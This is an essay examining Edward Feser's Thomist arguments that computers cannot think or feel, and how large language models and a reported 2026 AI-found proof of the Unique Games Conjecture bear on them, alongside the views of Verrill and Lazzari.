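A Thomist who denies that machines could feel needs more than the argument about concepts, and the artifact argument may supply it. Feser classes computers as artifacts rather than natural things. He illustrates the difference with a liana vine and a hammock that Tarzan makes by tying living vines together. The vine takes root and grows toward the light by its own nature. Aristotelians call it a substance, a thing with powers that aren't just the sum of what its parts can do. The hammock holds a sleeper only because Tarzan arranged the vines that way, and he has to keep retying them.

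Feser (2015) applied this to robots in *Aristotle watches Blade Runner*, a post about the film's replicants, manufactured slaves who look so human that it takes a psychological test to identify one. If replicants are just elaborate robots, he groups them with clocks and toaster ovens, and says they no more have reason than a statue of a man has eyes. If they have the unity of a living thing, and so are true substances, he says it is much more plausible that they really reason and have sensations, and that they would be human beings with an exotic origin, rather like clones.

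The artifact argument seems to rule out feelings in a computer or an ordinary robot, although Feser was mainly writing about reason. It doesn't rule them out in everything people might manufacture, because the argument depends on what a thing is, not where it came from. Simon Gaine, a Dominican theologian at Oxford, makes a related point in *God is an Artificer*, his reply to the 2016 article. He quotes Aquinas's view that natural things are in a way God's artifacts, made with natures of their own, and adds that God can give a thing its nature while a human craftsman only reshapes existing material. But people can start natural processes. A chemist who burns hydrogen makes real water, and a laboratory that grew an animal from cells would presumably have made a real animal.

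It is hard to see how anyone could check whether a machine is a substance. Feser's test is whether a thing has powers that don't reduce to those of its parts, and the ability to feel pain would surely be such a power. So he can't infer that a robot feels nothing from the fact that it isn't a substance, because he would already need to know that it feels nothing to show that it isn't one. He could point out that engineers put the robot together for their own purposes and can explain everything it does from its components, but a materialist will say that a good enough physiologist could explain everything a dog does from its parts too.

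## Do ChatGPT and later systems change his answer?

In the available transcripts, show notes and reliable written accounts of his recordings, Feser does not discuss ChatGPT or any other large language model, so his view of them has to come from his writing.

He held that view before ChatGPT existed. Three weeks after the Mind Matters podcast came out, Feser (2019) announced in *Review of Smith's The AI Delusion* that he had reviewed the economist Gary Smith's book, which he called excellent, for City Journal. In the review, he says that a computer understands what it processes no better than a slide rule understands the numbers on its surface. He borrows Smith's example of a program that searches texts for the word "betrayal". It will miss a story about betrayal that never uses the word and wrongly pick out a text that uses the word in some other way. Because the word and the idea usually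 turn up together, the program behaves roughly like someone who understands betrayal. Smith says that calling this intelligence is like supposing that climbing a tree is flying.

Feser clearly agrees with the comparison in the headline of Mind Matters' *If Computers Are Intelligent, Climbing a Tree Is Flying*. Climbing and flying both get you off the ground, but you can't fly by getting better at climbing.

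Feser's examples are now dated. He also wrote that a computer can't tell a real connection from a coincidence, such as a match between temperatures in an obscure Australian town and American share prices, because it has no concept of either. A current chatbot can name the theme of a story that never mentions it and explain why Australian weather doesn't move the stock market. Even in 2019, a reader of Feser's blog passed on a complaint that the review ignored word2vec, a technique that turns each word into a list of numbers based on the words that usually appear near it. A program that uses word2vec can connect "betrayal" with "treachery" when a text contains only one of them. Other readers answered that the numbers record which words appear near each other, not what they mean, and that the technique would produce results from gibberish too.

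Feser had allowed for improvements. He wrote that fixing the glitches would miss the point, because they "demonstrate that software is not doing the same kind of thing we do". He therefore counts failures as evidence against the machine without counting successes in its favour. This may be fair if we already know that software isn't doing the same kind of thing, just as a conjuror's flawless performance isn't evidence of magic when we know he is doing a trick. But if the argument depends on our already knowing this, the glitches can't be what proves it.

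### The case for human-level AI

Feser addressed language models directly in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (February 2026). He was responding to a Nature comment article by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, academics at the University of California, San Diego, whose fields include philosophy, linguistics and computer science. They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence as a system that "can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They require both breadth (ability in many domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance in each).

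Erika Johnson, who wrote about the article for their university, describes their evidence as rising from basic literacy and adequate conversation, through gold medals in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, to revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few people ever make. The authors thought the leading models had managed everything except the breakthroughs. Johnson also mentions a March 2025 study by other researchers at the university, in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they did the actual humans.

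The four say that we judge each other's intelligence this way, and they want machines held to the same standards. Nobody knows everything or can solve every problem, so a machine needn't either. People have false memories and biases, so a chatbot's invented facts shouldn't disqualify it. The physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, so an able body can't be a requirement. If you credit a stranger with intelligence after an hour of good conversation, without examining his brain, it seems arbitrary to deny it to a machine that does as well.

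### Feser's objections

Feser complains that the paper never explains the word "cognitive". If a cognitive task is one that takes intelligence, the paper's definition is circular. This is probably the least important of his complaints, because the paper could drop the word and list the tasks, as it more or less goes on to do.

He also finds the definition too broad. The authors count calculators and chess programs as narrow intelligences, but critics of AI say that these only mimic intelligence. Feser imagines a miner who defines gold as a yellow metal and concludes that what he has dug up must be gold. The miner may be right, but his definition also fits imitations of gold, so it can't show that he is right. Feser says that a definition of intelligence that a simulation could meet likewise assumes what the authors need to prove.

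Feser thinks a list of tasks would still miss the essence of intelligence. Scholastic philosophers distinguish a thing's essence from its "proper accidents", the features that follow from the essence. Water is clear, and liquid at room temperature, because of its chemical composition. Heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, has the same features, but Feser thinks its essence is different. For him, the essence of intelligence is the intellect's ability to form concepts and reason with them. Mathematics, language and science follow from that ability, but immaturity or brain damage can prevent them in someone who still has the ability.

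This is more informative than the Nature definition, but it also helps the other side. If mathematical ability follows from intelligence, it is a sign of intelligence, as being clear and liquid is a sign of water. Such signs can mislead, since heavy water is also clear and liquid. Still, the miner has only signs to go on, such as how heavy the lump is for its size. Feser explains what intelligence is but doesn't give a way to find out who has it.

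The authors say that an intelligent system need not copy the way human minds are built. Feser replies that you could defend calling a stone intelligent in the same way, and that they give no rule for when something is too unlike us to count as intelligent. (A stone fails their definition, though, because it can't do any of the tasks.) He says their evidence comes down to the Turing test, which concerns what would lead us to *judge* that a machine is intelligent, not what would *make* it intelligent.

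All this would leave the matter open, but Feser thinks we already know that computers don't understand what they write. He argues that they respond to the physical form of symbols and never to their meaning, even when they use machine learning. Because the word "love" usually expresses the concept of love, a good enough algorithm can still write the sort of thing a person might write, and more data gives only "a more convincing simulation". He calls this a "simple and straightforward conceptual point" about the methods, like his point about stage magicians, and not a rival explanation of the evidence.

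But a conjuror knows how the trick works, whereas Bergen, whom Johnson quotes, says of language models that "we do not understand why we were successful". Engineers write the training procedure, which adjusts billions of numbers until the program predicts text well, but they don't write the rules the program ends up following. Feser could answer that he doesn't need the details, because the program can only respond to physical properties. But he would agree that the same is true of neurons, so he has to rely on his argument that no physical process has a single definite meaning, and that argument is neither simple nor straightforward.

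One of his readers gave the post to Claude Opus 4.6, a model that Anthropic had released a couple of days earlier, and pasted its reply into the comments. The reply raised this same problem about neurons and asked why silicon couldn't serve an immaterial intellect as well as a brain does. Given the opposite prompt, Claude defended Feser just as fluently, and ended by saying that reasons move a real intellect while only a prompt moves Claude. The fact that Claude argued both sides doesn't prove much, since barristers also argue for whichever side hires them.

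### What could count against him?

Under the same post, a reader asked whether there is any specific thing that computers will never do because it takes intelligence. Another had the impression that Feser believed in such limits, and thought that a computer that made revolutionary mathematical discoveries without human help would prove him wrong. Someone else told both readers they were missing the point. None of the replies is identifiable as Feser's.

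Another Thomist, Verrill (2023), was willing to name a test in *Comment*, an editorial for the Dominican journal New Blackfriars. He said that it takes an immaterial intellect to recognise that a conclusion *must* follow from its premises, so he wouldn't expect a wholly material thing to manage this in every situation. The ChatGPT of the day did struggle, especially with valid arguments that have a false premise, such as "All fish can fly, a trout is a fish, so a trout can fly." If later versions mastered the skill, he wrote, this would "surely challenge" the traditional arguments for the immateriality of the intellect.

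On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem in theoretical computer science. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that the conjecture implies many optimisation problems are extremely hard even if you only want an answer slightly closer to the best one than a standard method gives. The proof came with a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked toward a proof for years. She found the paper horribly written and said it "invents a completely new bizarre code". OpenAI released 372 results that day, and Aaronson wrote that people had apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet.

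Verrill was thinking of arguments of every kind, and the proof is one success in one field, so it isn't quite what he asked for. Lean can also check whether a formal step is valid, and nobody thinks it has an intellect. But finding a proof is usually much harder than checking it, and a system that couldn't keep track of what follows from what would be very unlikely to have found this one. The proof also looks like the kind of breakthrough that was still missing according to the Nature paper. So by Verrill's standard, the traditional arguments do face a challenge.

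ChatGPT and later systems don't change the conclusion of Feser's argument, because none of its premises is about what machines can produce. The steps of the proof by OpenAI's system fit rival rules as well as they fit the rules of logic, just as a calculator's sums fit quus as well as addition, so Ross could say that the system only simulates proving theorems. The argument would predict limits on what machines can produce only with the added premise that some results require real thought, and Feser's 2026 post doesn't say that. Hochschild's *What Scholasticism Can Teach Us About AI Consciousness* (2026) comes close to denying it. Defending a remark by Pope Leo XIV, he accepts that engineers might make a machine's behaviour indistinguishable from ours, but says that an "ontological difference", a difference in what the two things are, would remain.

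The Unique Games proof is a problem for Feser's view that the intelligence in a computer belongs to its designers and users. That view is plausible for the slide rule in his City Journal review, but if almost nobody understood the proof when OpenAI released it, it is hard to say whose intelligence it came from. Feser could answer that people gave the symbols their meanings, so it is a proof only for readers like us. That would explain why the symbols mean anything, but not who worked out the argument.

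Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, complains about a "neverending shell game" in which sceptics name a feat that would change their minds and then, once AI has done it, name another. He was writing about sceptics in general, and the complaint doesn't apply to Feser's 2026 post because Feser names no such feat there. Some critics would count that as a worse fault, because an argument that no machine's behaviour could refute can't be used to predict what machines will do. As one of Feser's readers pointed out, computers that could do any human job would have massive consequences whether or not they really thought.

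A claim can be true even if no experiment could refute it. One example is that there is no largest prime number. Mathematicians all accept the proof of this, but many philosophers reject Feser's premise that physical facts can't determine a meaning.

Another worry is what the intellect is for. A contributor to The New Atlantis raised a similar worry about consciousness years ago, when a colleague asked how far he and Feser would concede AI might get. He suggested that if a machine could do most of what the mind does without any first-person experience, little would be left of our view of consciousness, so he called the Chinese room a "remarkably tepid defense of consciousness". The same worry applies to the intellect. If a material system can find a proof, we don't seem to need an immaterial power to explain how mathematicians find theirs. Feser can reply that he argues from what it is to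 grasp a concept, not from what the intellect produces. He would still have to explain what that grasp contributes when a mathematician works out a proof.

### A Thomist who looks at the language

Lazzari (2025), in *Does AI Have a Soul?*, a lecture for the Thomistic Institute, argued that AI lacks genuine abstraction and intentionality. He has paid more attention than Feser to what chatbots do with language, and has considered a Thomist argument that they have souls:

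1. Anything that uses grammatical sentences to say something general about a particular thing, such as "the book is blue", grasps general concepts.
2. Anything that grasps general concepts has an immaterial intellect.
3. Chatbots use sentences in this way.
4. So chatbots have immaterial intellects.

Verrill thought that a good enough performance by a machine would count against the view that the intellect is immaterial. Someone certain that the intellect is immaterial could instead conclude that the machine had a soul.

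Lazzari accepts that grasping general concepts takes an immaterial intellect, but he denies that producing well-formed sentences is enough to prove such a grasp. He also denies that chatbots really say anything about anything. For Aquinas, people form concepts by abstraction, drawing out what is common to the particular things they have met through the senses. A model that learns only from text has never met the things the text describes. Lazzari draws on the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who imagine a model that learns from English text and from photographs, with nothing to connect the two. It could not say how many dogs in a picture are jumping, because nothing in its training links the word "dog" to the animals. Critics call language models "stochastic parrots" because they produce statistically likely strings of words without meaning anything by them.

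This case is easier to test than Feser's, and part of it is out of date. Many current models learn from pictures matched with text and can answer questions about dogs in photographs. Some critics also took the parrot label to imply that language models must fail on truly new problems, but the models no longer do. Aaronson (2026) used the label as a joke in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, and then had to explain this to people on social media.

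Lazzari has another reason for his denial besides the lack of pictures. He considers whether programmers might put concepts into a chatbot through its training data, much as Aquinas says God gives angels their concepts directly. He concludes that they can't, because a program that calculates how often parts of its data go together never grasps any whole thing as the kind of thing it is. That would apply to pictures as much as to words. But this is a claim about the chatbot's process rather than its performance, so to defend it Lazzari, like Feser, needs a reason to think that no physical process could amount to grasping a concept.
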